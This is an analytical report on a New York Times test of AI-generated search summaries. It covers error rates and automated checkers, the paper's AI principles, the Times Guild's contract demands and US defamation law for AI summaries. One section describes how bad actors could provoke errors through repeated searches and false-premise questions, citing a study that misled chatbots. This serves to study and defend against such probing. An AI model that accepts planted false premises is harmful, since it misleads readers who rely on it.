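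When errors are rare, even a good checker raises mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 statements are wrong, a checker that catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the correct ones would raise about 60 alarms, 50 of them false. It would also flag 23% of entirely correct five-statement summaries. Reviewing these alarms would waste a lot of an editor's time, but they matter less on a search page, which can drop a flagged summary and show only the links. Dropping flagged summaries is probably the best safeguard available against unsupported statements and misreadings, if the Times can accept losing about a quarter of its good summaries.

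The same arithmetic applies to the browser study, because a language model did the grading there too. If the model failed 5% of correct sentences, about a quarter of the sentences it failed were correct. Vectara, a company that ranks language models by how faithfully they summarize supplied articles, also relies on automated grading. Its researchers have since built a new checker because existing ones have limitations, as they explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Error rates from different checkers are therefore hard to compare.

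Asking a model to review its own work is a cheaper version of the idea, but it still adds cost and can miss subtle errors, according to *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025). Neither method will catch the $6 toll; that requires a separate search for newer articles.

Withholding summaries on sensitive topics would barely change the error rate, since accuracy in the browser study ranged only from 80.7% for articles about guns to 85.7% for articles about courts. The type of question matters more. The EBU's journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Both answers are numbers, but the death toll had kept changing.

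It makes sense to withhold summaries on breaking news, where they are more likely to be wrong, and on accusations against living people, where a mistake does more harm and could bring a legal claim. The publisher would have to build these refusals into the page, since the assistants in the EBU study declined only 17 of 3,113 questions.

Editors can also read a random sample of summaries after the fact. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 faulty summaries in 100,000. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean summaries, or 250 hours of reading at five minutes each.

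Sampling is much better at exposing a bad system. At the illustrative rate of 4.9%, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 faulty summaries, and editors would know within days that something was wrong. They could find more errors per hour by concentrating on breaking news and on summaries that barely passed the automated check, but the error rate in that sample would not represent the overall rate.

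Reader reports cost the paper little, but they will miss most errors because many readers see no need to open the articles. In BBC research from October 2025, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. The people most likely to complain are those a summary misrepresents, because they already know the facts. To act on a complaint, the paper needs a stored copy of the summary and the passages it was based on, because the same search may produce different text the next day.

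### People who try to provoke mistakes

Tani asked what would stop a malicious actor from spending all day trying to get the tool to write "something stupid", at a time when the paper's political enemies want to discredit its journalism. Running enough ordinary searches might work. If 4.9% of summaries contain an error, someone who runs 60 searches has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Most of the errors would be dull, but the person could keep searching and publish only the worst.

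Misleading questions would speed this up. Suzgun and colleagues slipped small false details into questions about real news events. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions dropped to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Readers who misremember a story introduce the same kind of error by accident, so a publisher has reason to test for it even if nobody is trying to trick the system. The chatbot that noticed the most false details gave fewer correct answers than one that noticed fewer, because the latter was better at finding the right source. Improving search is therefore a partial defense.

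A newspaper's archive is also harder to tamper with than the open web, because outsiders cannot add articles to the Times the way they can publish web pages for a chatbot to find.

People can still type whatever they like into the search box. The Times can limit how many summaries each visitor gets and omit the summary when the articles contradict the premise of a question. It also needs a way to turn off summaries for a subject within minutes. Stored copies of the summaries also help, because someone who wants to embarrass the Times could also fake a screenshot, and the paper would need a record to show that its page never produced the text.

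## Does the test fit the paper's own rules on AI?

The Times Guild says the search test violates the paper's own standards on AI. The main ones are three short principles for using generative AI "in the newsroom and Opinion", which the Times adopted on 14 March 2024. Sam Dolnick, a deputy managing editor, and Zach Seward, the editorial director for AI initiatives, issued them. InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles* reprints the full text.

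Under the first principle, AI is a tool that serves the paper's mission, for example by translating articles or reading them aloud. Under the second, journalists must manage the work and answer for it. Any use of generative AI in the newsroom has to start with facts that Times journalists have vetted and, "as with everything else we produce, must be reviewed by editors". Under the third, the paper should tell readers how it created its work and, when it makes substantial use of generative AI, explain how human oversight reduces risks such as bias or inaccuracy.

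The text was public by 17 May 2024, when Conffab's *Principles for Using Generative A.I. in The Times's Newsroom* (2024) linked to it, and the Times does not appear to have revised it since. In March 2026, TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026) quoted the text's requirements for vetting and editors' review as current policy.

The Times has also given readers a more specific list of how it uses AI, which LexBlog's *How The New York Times Uses AI in Journalism* reproduces. Editors may use AI for first drafts of headlines, "summaries of Times articles" and similar text, always with human oversight and review. The paper does not use AI to write articles, and its journalists are responsible for everything it publishes. In November 2026, three months after the test became public, Abu-Fadel still described the paper's public explainer on AI as promising human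 guidance and review.

Staff have also had internal rules since February 2025, when the company opened AI tools to its newsroom and product teams, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). They may use AI to summarize articles or draft social media posts. eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* reports that they may not use it to draft or significantly revise an article, or publish AI images and video without a label.

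### Who checked the output of earlier tools

The newsroom's earlier AI tools all had a journalist between the output and the reader. One of them, the spreadsheet-like Cheatsheet, lets reporters run tested AI routines, such as extracting quotes, translating or sorting, on large sets of records. It labels the columns AI has filled in so reporters know to verify them. As of IRE's 2025 article, it had helped with dozens of investigations, including one into China's misuse of American money meant for panda conservation.

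The newsroom also uses semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, on large collections such as the Epstein files. This is less risky than generated text because the search returns original documents, which the reporter then reads.

The Epstein Files Engine, the document system that later grew into News Agent, did write text. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model turned a reporter's question into database queries that searched the Justice Department's files, the Times's archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein. The model then wrote a report with citations, including a section on what journalists had already published.

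The Engine is technically close to the reader search page, since both answer a query with AI text that draws on Times articles. But the paper trained the Engine's users. It had them check the Engine's findings against the cited documents, warned them not to trust its statistics, and told them to add their own reporting.

Even a trained reporter could verify every citation and still miss a relevant page. The Engine had a filter for pages that the government had released more than once, and a sample query that Nguyen and colleagues printed skips the pages the filter flagged. The team later labeled 400 pairs of pages and estimated that only 28% of flagged pages were real duplicates. It had accepted false matches to catch more of the true duplicates, and the filter caught an estimated 86% of them, but the team measured the filter's accuracy only after the rush of reporting was over.

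Before they get access to News Agent, journalists must complete training in legal standards, according to Abu-Fadel.

### The months before the test

In March 2026 Isaac Aronow, an associate editor for games who sits on the Guild's bargaining committee, said, "We're not generating text and putting it on the website yet." Aronow added that management said it wouldn't, but that it could change its mind at any moment. The interview appeared in NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*.

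Taken literally, the remark overlooks headlines and summaries that editors draft with AI, so Aronow probably meant text published without an editor. The account of management's position is also second-hand and comes from the union side. Marc Lacey, a managing editor who answered two questions for the same article, did not address it. Lacey wrote that the paper favored safeguards and already had them, and pointed to the public principles. If management did give the assurance, it lasted about four months, until management told the Guild about the search test in July. That would give the Guild good reason to distrust management, but going back on an assurance is not the same as breaking the principles.

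Also in March, a reader told the Times that its 6 January review of the novel *Watching Over Her* resembled an earlier review in The Guardian. The freelance critic, Alex Preston, admitted that he had used an AI tool on the draft and had not noticed that it added material from The Guardian. TheWrap reported that the Times would no longer work with Preston. In an editors' note dated 30 March, reproduced in Lee's *A clear violation*, the Times said that both the reliance on AI and the unattributed material violated its standards.

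The Times later reminded freelancers that they may not use generative AI to help write any part of a story. Dupré reported in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers About AI* that the ban also covers AI search products such as Google's AI Overviews. Staff journalists work under separate guidelines.

A staff error that spring was closer to what could go wrong on the search page. A 15 April article about Canadian politics attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. The Times corrected the article weeks later and added, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned."

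Human review does not stop every AI error, since both texts were published and the copied passages stayed up for almost 12 weeks. A defender of the search test could fairly ask how much an editor's reading would add. But in each case the Times could name a person who should have caught the mistake. In Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy*, Seward said the newsroom is taught never to attribute an error to AI. That rule is sensible for a reporter using a tool, but it is difficult to apply to a search summary that no reporter or editor has handled.

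### Do the principles require an editor to read each text?

The Guild's charge holds only if the principles require editors to review each AI-generated text, the principles cover the search page, and no other kind of review can satisfy them. The Times has not publicly answered the charge, but its documents and practices suggest a defense on each point.

The sentence about editors requires them to review the "use" of generative AI, and a use could be a whole feature. In that case, editors who approved the design of the search page and tested it would have reviewed the use without reading each summary. The sentence also doesn't specify that review must come before publication, whereas the list for readers does so for translations.

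The Times could add that the stricter reading would forbid too much. If an editor had to read every AI text in advance, the paper could never offer readers a tool that answers their questions, however accurate it became. The principles refer to "uses of generative A.I. we have yet to discover", so Dolnick and Seward presumably did not mean to rule out a whole class of them in 2024.

The Guild can point to the comparison in the same sentence, "as with everything else we produce". Times editors read each article before it runs, rather than approving a reporter's general method and letting the stories go out unread. The paper's practice also fits the Guild's reading. When it told readers about AI drafts of headlines and summaries, it promised review of that work and mentioned no exception for automated features. The Guild's is the more natural reading of the text. If the rule prevents the Times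 from offering a useful tool, that is a reason to amend the rule.

### Is a search summary journalism or a product feature?

The principles cover the newsroom and the Opinion section, and a search page may belong to neither. Product teams often run such features at publishers, and the Times has not disclosed which department runs this one. The Times already shows readers automated output that no editor approves item by item. Machine learning selects some of the recommended articles on its home page, using factors such as a reader's history and rough location. The Times could argue that search is also a way of finding journalism, and that the journalism is the article behind the link. This is its best defense, because the dispute over what "reviewed" means does not matter if the principles do not cover the page.

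But a summary, unlike a recommendation, makes claims about the world. In the earlier invented example, a link to the toll story only points to an article, while "The toll is $9" is a statement of fact under the Times's name. It can be wrong just as a sentence in a news story can, and a driver who relies on it will not care which department runs the page. The principles also require that readers be able to trust "any information presented to them", a phrase broad enough to include search results.

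An arbitrator considered a similar question at Politico, a political news outlet. One of its AI tools, Report-Builder, wrote 500-word reports for subscribers that cited Politico journalists' work and that no editor reviewed. Another published live summaries of political events on the home page without human editing. In November 2025 the arbitrator found that both violated the union contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico later agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries (NewsGuild, 2026).

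TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025) reports that Politico argued Report-Builder was the work of engineers and so fell outside the newsroom. The article is syndicated and is weak evidence for the details, but if it is right, Politico's defense that the tool was only a product failed. The case is still an imperfect guide to the Times, because the arbitrator was enforcing a contract that required human oversight of AI in newsgathering, while the Times's principles are a policy the company wrote for itself. Politico's tools had also made documented errors, and no one has published an example of an error from the Times's page.

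### Can other checks replace an editor's reading?

The search page seems to meet the principles' requirement to start from vetted facts, because it draws on articles that Times journalists have reported and edited. But the principles also require review, and the Poilievre correction shows why. The politician's views were real, but a tool introduced an error by summarizing them and putting the summary in quotation marks.

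Testing the system is a better substitute, and the Times already has a method for it called Stet, created by Duy Nguyen and Rubina Fillion of the AI team. Editors first write down what makes a good summary. Some criteria are simple, such as a limit of two sentences, and others need judgment, such as whether the summary conveys the main point or misrepresents the tone. Software then scores every AI summary against these criteria, and editors read a random sample. Nguyen wrote for IRE that checking a few outputs by eye is not enough, because a prompt that works on five articles may fail on the next 50.

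The Times has not disclosed whether it uses something like Stet on the search page. If it does, the summaries have some oversight, since editors would have set the standard and would see how often the tool met it. But Nguyen described Stet alongside Echo, whose summaries editors edit before publication. There, the scores help editors improve the tool, and a person still approves the text. On the search page, the scores would have to replace that approval, and checking a sample afterwards cannot help a reader who has already relied on a wrong summary.

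Other newsrooms may accept that trade-off. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model that news organizations can adapt, allows AI text such as chatbot responses to be "published without prior human review". The conditions are clear safeguards, verified source material and regular monitoring by the editorial team. A search page that met them would be defensible under journalism ethics. The template is a weaker defense against the charge that the Times breached its own principles, because those principles don't include the exception that the template states openly.

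The Guild therefore has the stronger case that the test departs from the published rules, although the Times could reasonably argue that the rules never covered search. Even if they didn't, anyone who has read that AI summaries of Times articles always get human review would expect the same of summaries on the search page. The Times could resolve this by publishing an exception for the search page and listing the checks it uses there instead.

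Jim Luttrell, the Guild's chair, told Tani that the paper's AI policies are "meaningless" because management can change or violate them as it likes. That is too strong for the newsroom, where the Times cut ties with a critic for relying on AI, but it fits management better because the principles include no procedure for deciding whether the company itself has broken them. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reported in April that the company was reluctant to put its rule on human guidance and review into a union contract, arguing that changing technology requires flexibility.

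### What unreviewed text does to the paper's claim

Tani's objection would apply however the rules were worded. News organizations like the Times present themselves as a defense against deepfakes, bots and invented facts, which they can do because people check their work. Tani argued that removing those people "even in a small way" undercuts the value of the organizations' journalism at a time when AI text is everywhere.

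The argument is plausible, but there is no evidence yet of how Times readers react to the summaries. Some may treat them as a convenience and judge the paper by its articles, which still go through editing. The harm would arise when readers do not distinguish the summaries from the articles. If they see an error in a summary, they may reasonably conclude that the Times made it, and the paper could not truthfully reply that an editor had checked the summary.

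The Times's own AI team has described a use of AI that would avoid most of this conflict. Nguyen and colleagues, who include Seward, argue that newsroom agents work best as interfaces to source material and "not as autonomous writers". They were writing about tools for reporters, but their argument also applies to the search page. The conflict comes from the few sentences that the model writes itself. A page with only links and excerpts would raise little dispute under the principles, because those lead readers to work that journalists wrote and editors checked.

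## What does the journalists' union object to, and what does it want?

The Times Guild objects to management alone deciding how the paper uses AI. It wants limits in the labor contract, where an outside arbitrator could enforce them. Talks had already stalled on this point when management announced the search test. The Guild is not trying to keep AI out of the newsroom. Isaac Aronow, the games editor on its bargaining committee, told NewsGuild, the parent union, that AI had helped colleagues track ships evading sanctions and study bomb craters in Gaza.

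### The negotiations

After a bitter public fight over the previous contract in 2022, management tried to start early and made a first proposal in October 2025, Axios reported. In January 2026 the Guild proposed a new AI section that would set out how the company could use AI, require disclosure in stories and give employees a share of the money from AI companies, according to TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks*.

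Management struck out the whole text and instead offered one paragraph that would set up a committee to discuss generative AI. The paragraph was similar to one in the contract of the Tech Guild, a separate union unit at the Times. In February management said it would accept the journalists' union's terms on accommodations for disabled employees if the union accepted the AI paragraph. The union told members that management was holding the accommodations "hostage". The Times replied that both texts resembled language the parent union had recently agreed to for another unit. By April the two sides had tentatively settled the disability terms anyway.

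The offer of a committee added little, since the Guild already had one, which Aronow co-chaired. The Guild's next draft kept its original demands and added the committee. Management struck out the demands again and, Aronow said, inserted a waiver, although its negotiators would not call it that. A union that accepts a waiver gives up its right to bargain over a subject, so the Guild could have ended up with less say over AI than before. Only the union's account of this exchange is public.

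The contract expired on 28 February. Over the following week, hundreds of employees emailed executives about the union's priorities, though Breaker reported that some members were frustrated with the lack of progress. On 7 April, after the plagiarized book review, the Guild's AI subcommittee wrote to management that the paper's AI standards were "woefully inadequate". At a session on 27 April, management struck out or altered most of the AI proposals, including the one on human oversight, Aronow told CJR.

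In May, Guild members coordinated a day of working from home and then rallied outside the Times building, the start of what Breaker called a "Hot Labor Summer". A Times spokesperson accused the Guild of slow-walking the negotiations, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. The NewsGuild of New York, the local union, also filed an unfair labor practice charge for the Times Guild, alleging that the company had refused repeated requests for information about AI. Its announcement, *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), also covers a separate dispute in which the Tech Guild accuses management of using AI to monitor its members' performance. The local filed two grievances and another charge in that dispute.

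Management announced the search test at a bargaining session in July, less than three months after rejecting or rewriting the oversight clause. That timing helps explain why the session became heated. The two sides met again in August without resolving the AI terms, The Next Web reported. On 17 September, Guild members handed fliers to guests arriving at the paper's anniversary gala while a billboard truck displayed their messages nearby, according to Katz. Phillips (2026), in *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK*, wrote nine days later that AI and health care costs were still sticking points. No outlet appears to have reported a settlement or a strike vote at the Times by early December.

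The delay probably hurts the Guild more than it hurts management on this issue. Until the two sides agree on an oversight clause, the Guild has none to enforce and the Times can keep running the search page.

### What each demand would change

The oversight clause would require a human to oversee any use of AI. This would change little in practice for articles, because the paper's principles already call for review by editors; it would mainly give the union a way to enforce that rule. The clause could also determine whether the paper can offer AI-generated search summaries.

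The disclosure clause would turn another existing principle into an obligation. In the April letter, Guild members wrote that the company often fails to disclose how it uses AI in stories and has sometimes credited AI with work that people did. TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper's AI Policies as 'Woefully Inadequate'* notes that the Guild did not identify the stories, so outsiders can't check the claim. For search, the clause would probably require a label on each summary.

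Reporters would also gain the right to remove their byline from a story if the paper used AI on it without their knowledge. The newspaper chain McClatchy shows why they might want this. Its tool, built on Anthropic's Claude, repackages stories for particular audiences and can keep the reporter's name on the result. At McClatchy's Sacramento Bee, which has had AI provisions in its union contract since February, reporters withhold their bylines from these versions. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania had no union, and its AI versions credited the reporter. Its journalists then unionized, an effort that began over those bylines, according to NewsGuild's *AI fight explodes + Guild job opening*. A byline right would not affect The New York Times's search summaries unless they carried reporters' names, and Tani's article does not mention any bylines on them.

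The Guild and management are closest to agreement on limiting digital replicas. Aronow did not want management to create "an AI-generated robot Isaac talking about sudoku tips". Management has offered to guarantee that it will not replicate an employee's image, voice or likeness without consent. It has also addressed the Guild's concerns about AI in performance reviews, according to CJR's sources.

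The Guild also wants a share of what AI companies pay to license the paper's work. In January it asked for 25% of net revenue from these deals. By August, Tani reported, the figure was 22.5% of income from AI training deals. If those deals hypothetically brought in $10 million a year, the Guild's share would be $2.25 million, or $1,500 for each of 1,500 members if they split it equally. Aronow argues that the expired contract already pays writers a percentage when the Times licenses an individual article, for example to a publisher in Brazil, but pays nothing when it licenses the whole archive. A shared pool makes sense for an archive because nobody can say how much any one article contributed to a model. The pool would not pay anyone for the search summaries, though, because the Times is using its own articles and no AI company is buying them.

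Little on this list concerns job security. Aronow said the Guild already had strong contract language on automation and subcontracting, so its AI proposal concentrates on ethics and licensing. Many other newsroom unions have to fight for job protections as well.

### Which wordings would allow an instant summary?

If the oversight clause requires an editor to read every summary before readers see it, Tani is right that it would make the search tool impractical. If the tool produced 10,000 summaries a day and an editor took five minutes to check each one against its sources, the checking would take about 833 hours a day, or 104 eight-hour shifts.

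Editors could instead approve summaries of common searches in advance. A search for "McGeorge Bundy" would then show the stored summary, and searches without one would show only links. This would work for settled subjects but poorly for news, because each new article could make a summary outdated.

The exact wording of the Guild's clause is not public. Whether it would end the search test depends on how the two sides define "oversight", which need not mean reading each text. An editor who sets the tests for a system, reads samples of its output and can switch it off also oversees it in an ordinary sense. The last three rows below are clauses from existing contracts, as described in NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The first three rows are illustrations.

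| Contract wording | Could the page show instant summaries? |
| --- | --- |
| A journalist approves each AI text before readers see it | No, except for summaries approved in advance |
| All AI use has human oversight, with no definition | Unclear, so an arbitrator might have to decide |
| Editors test the system, sample its output and can switch it off | Yes |
| Employees may use AI as a "complementary tool" but not as the primary means of creating editorial work (The New Republic) | Probably not, if a summary counts as editorial work |
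| The company clearly labels AI-generated content (Ziff Davis) | Yes, with a label |
| A committee discusses the effects of generative AI (Times Tech Guild) | Yes |

The third wording looks like the natural compromise because the Guild would get checks it could enforce and the Times could keep the feature. The clause would need to specify details such as how many summaries editors must read and how quickly they must remove a wrong one. Otherwise, a brief check once a month might satisfy it. Neither side has publicly proposed such a clause.

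Readers would still see text that no journalist had read, so a Guild member could object that this gives up the main principle. Anyone who thinks the Times should never publish such text should prefer the first wording. But the Guild says it wants guardrails to protect readers' trust, and a well-run sampling system might do that for a search page.

### Lacey's reply, and Luttrell's

Marc Lacey, one of the two managing editors who represent management in the talks, has argued that the paper already has safeguards and that a contract is the wrong place for more of them. In a letter to staff on 7 April, he wrote that both sides want strong standards but disagree about putting "restrictions and prohibitions into a contract lasting several years" while the technology changes quickly.

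This argument has some merit. A clause written in 2023 for the last contract would have come about two years before the company decided to open AI tools to its newsroom. It might have banned something useful or failed to cover the search page. Management at ProPublica, the nonprofit investigative newsroom, has made the same argument to its union.

But Lacey's argument is strongest against detailed bans and weak against some other rules. A duty to tell readers about AI text does not become obsolete when the models improve. Management was also willing to put digital replicas in the contract, though that technology is changing quickly too. A contract can also allow for change, for example by requiring notice and new talks before the company introduces a tool, or by letting either side reopen the AI section each year.

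When asked why the Times would not share AI licensing income, Lacey made a third argument, that its journalists are among the highest paid in the industry and that licensing has long helped fund the newsroom, which has added hundreds of roles in recent years. A pool would leave less for hiring, so members would be choosing, at least in part, between money for themselves and money for the newsroom. But he did not explain why writers should get a percentage when the company licenses one article and nothing when it licenses all of them.

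Luttrell, the Guild's chair, called the AI policies "meaningless" because the union can't enforce them. The union can only complain if management breaks a policy, but if management breaks a contract, it can file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator.

Management's offer in late February would not have solved this. Lacey and his fellow managing editor Carolyn Ryan told union members that it gave assurances that AI use "would be informed by" the current guidelines, with flexibility to change course. The company could consult a guideline, decide against it and still say the guideline had informed the decision, so an arbitrator would have little to enforce.

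### What enforceable clauses have achieved elsewhere

Politico is the clearest example. Its journalists' 2024 contract requires human oversight, and it also requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. In August 2024 the union filed grievances over the live summaries and Report-Builder.

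Politico's management defended Report-Builder by placing it "outside the newsroom", MediaPost reported. Management also argued that experimental AI tools were exempt from its normal editorial standards, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*. The Times similarly calls its search page an "experimental feature".

According to the union, the arbitrator's ruling of 26 November 2025 also found fault with Politico for launching both tools without notice or bargaining and for leaving errors in the live summaries uncorrected. He wrote, in a passage quoted by NewsGuild, that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match people's accuracy and reliability. That wording does not rule out a more accurate tool with better checks. Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision (Ponsford,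 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced the outcome on 22 May 2026, which was a complete victory for the union but came 21 months after the first grievances. An oversight clause at the Times might work just as slowly, and a small test could end before an arbitrator heard the case.

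A notice clause could work faster. Even if management had told the Guild about the search test on 1 July, a 60-day wait would have delayed the launch until 30 August, a week after Tani reported that the page was already live. But the Times could argue that a search page doesn't affect anyone's job duties, so a clause like Politico's wouldn't require notice.

More than three dozen NewsGuild contracts now cover AI, by the union's count, but they vary a lot. Unionized staff at Forbes ratified their first contract on 1 September 2026, after more than four years and two work stoppages. The contract highlights in NewsGuild of New York's *Forbes Union wins first contract four years after unionizing* (2026) include a firewall between the editorial and business sides but do not mention AI. The full contract may still have an AI clause, though the union would probably have advertised a strong one.

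Management at The Seattle Times struck out all of the union's AI proposals in the spring. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026) reports that by 30 September management had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. The union was still picketing that day because the promise did not protect other jobs, such as those of copy editors and photographers. Employees of The Philadelphia Inquirer have approved a three-year contract with AI guardrails, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*.

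In the most recent case, nearly 96% of the almost 300 union members at Reuters voted on 16 November 2026 on whether to authorize a strike, and 94% of those voting said yes, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Unionized Journalists At Reuters Overwhelmingly Authorize Strike* (2026). Three weeks later the union reached a tentative three-year deal with a 12% raise and "new guardrails on AI", Lindsay (2026) reported on 7 December in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract*. Members were due to vote on the deal the next day, according to Roush's *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal* (2026).

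Neither report gives the wording of the guardrails, which could be anything from a committee to a ban on unedited text. The wording matters for the Times because the same local union represents both newsrooms. If Reuters journalists accepted a clause that lets editors oversee a system without reading every text, the Times Guild would find it harder to insist on a stricter one.

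## Who is responsible for a wrong summary, and must it be labelled?

Suppose the Times has published two accurate articles about a bribery case in a fictional city. One reports that prosecutors charged the harbor commissioner, Ann Marlow, with taking bribes, and the other that a jury convicted a contractor in the same case. A reader searches for "Marlow bribery", and the AI summary states that a jury convicted Marlow, who has not yet stood trial.

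Marlow would most likely sue The New York Times Company for defamation, because the sentence appeared on its page. The company behind the language model is a possible second defendant. In the United States, Marlow could easily show that the summary was wrong but would struggle to show the kind of fault the law requires.

### What Marlow would have to prove

The rules vary by state, but a plaintiff usually has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, that it harmed their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. Most of this is easy to show here, because the summary names Marlow, "convicted" means something different from "charged", and one reader is enough. If the page carried a warning, the Times could argue that readers knew not to rely on the summary, but people search a newspaper's archive to find out what happened.

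Fault is the hardest part to prove, because of a case the Times itself won. In 1960 it printed a civil rights advertisement that contained several factual errors, and L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 in a state court. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official who sues over a statement about their official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, this does not require ill will. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) the Court added that a defendant is reckless only if they had serious doubts about the truth of the statement, so carelessness is not enough.

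Both forms of actual malice depend on somebody's state of mind, and nobody at the Times had read the Marlow summary. With an article, there is usually someone to question. When Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, sued the Times over a 2017 editorial, the case turned on what James Bennet, the editor who had added the false passage, knew at the time. (A jury found for the Times in April 2025.)

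Marlow might reply that the company knew the truth, since the article about the charges was in its archive and the system had retrieved it. Sullivan made much the same argument, because the Times had articles on file that contradicted the advertisement. But the Court held that knowledge had to be "brought home to the persons in the Times' organization having responsibility" for publishing the advertisement. For the search page, those people are presumably the ones who built and approved the tool, and they had never seen this summary.

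A better argument for Marlow is that releasing the tool was itself reckless. Its builders surely knew that some summaries would be wrong, but that is different from having serious doubts about a particular statement. If tests had shown that the tool often reported charges as convictions, and managers had launched it anyway, a jury could more easily find recklessness. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for a document like The Washington Post's internal review of its AI podcasts.

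Marlow's case also gets stronger if the page shows the same false sentence after Marlow has emailed the paper to complain, because somebody at the Times then knows about the error. Courts usually treat an online article as published once, on the day it goes up. A summary that a model writes anew for every search could count as a new publication each time, though this is unsettled. A publisher that can't switch off summaries about a person within hours is therefore taking a legal risk as well as an editorial one.

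If the summary had wrongly named a private citizen, many states would require proof only of negligence, not actual malice. The court would ask whether the Times had taken reasonable care in its testing, its automated checks and its decision to show summaries about criminal cases, and would not need to examine what anyone was thinking. But since 2020 a New York statute has required private plaintiffs to prove actual malice too when the statement concerns a matter of public interest, which would help the Times in its home state.

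An editor who read the Marlow summary, had doubts and let it through would give Marlow the evidence that is otherwise missing. A proper check would have removed the error, leaving Marlow nothing to sue over. But when an error is published, the publisher may be safer under *Sullivan* if no editor read the summary first, which creates an awkward incentive not to check.

### Why Section 230 probably does not help

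Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives websites in the United States a broad defense. Courts can't treat a site as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a reader posts a false claim about Marlow in the comments under a Times article, Marlow can sue the reader but generally not the Times. The Times has no such protection for its own articles.

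Search engines have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act for years. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because a search result ran his name together with the words "indecency with a child", which came from an unrelated case listed next to his. A federal appeals court ruled for Google because the words were someone else's and Google's automatic edits had not materially changed them.

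An AI summary is harder to defend this way, because the false sentence may not appear in any of the sources. Neither article about the bribery case reported that a jury convicted Marlow. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is its provider, which seems to include a company whose system wrote the sentence. Google could still argue that a summary of other people's pages is only a more elaborate excerpt, and no American appeals court appears to have decided the question for generated text.

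The Times would gain little even if Google won that argument. Its page summarizes its own journalism, so there is usually no other provider to hold responsible. The Times might argue that an outside company's model wrote the summary, if it uses one, but it chose the articles and presumably wrote the instructions, so it is at least partly responsible for the result.

### What courts have decided so far

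The most complete American ruling came in May 2025, when a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had generated, in response to a journalist, a false claim that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and that he had no damages to recover. It also found that knowing a product can make mistakes does not amount to actual malice.

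The part about malice could help the Times against Marlow, but the rest would help it less. ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors, and he quickly found that the claim was untrue. An ordinary reader who sees the Marlow summary on the Times's site has much less reason to doubt it.

*Battle v. Microsoft* involved an error closer to Marlow's. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, alleged that Bing's AI search had mixed accurate facts about him with accurate facts about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of plotting against the United States. In 2024 a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the court did not rule on who is liable for such a mixture.

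Conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is still pending. He alleges that its Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Adams wrote that ordinary defamation precedents were enough to decide the motion. A judge generally assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed anyone.

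One of those allegations addresses the missing state of mind. Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says the chatbot's replies confirmed it. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, since it can be as false as anything else it generates. If Starbuck proved the claim, though, he would show that people at Google intended the harm. Marlow has no reason to allege anything similar about a tool that merely confused two defendants.

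Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary Google places above search results. Wolf River alleges that the summary included a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Its claim could test the law on search summaries more directly than Starbuck's claim, but by the end of 2025 no court had decided whether Google was liable.

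In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that the company is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Google plans to appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*).

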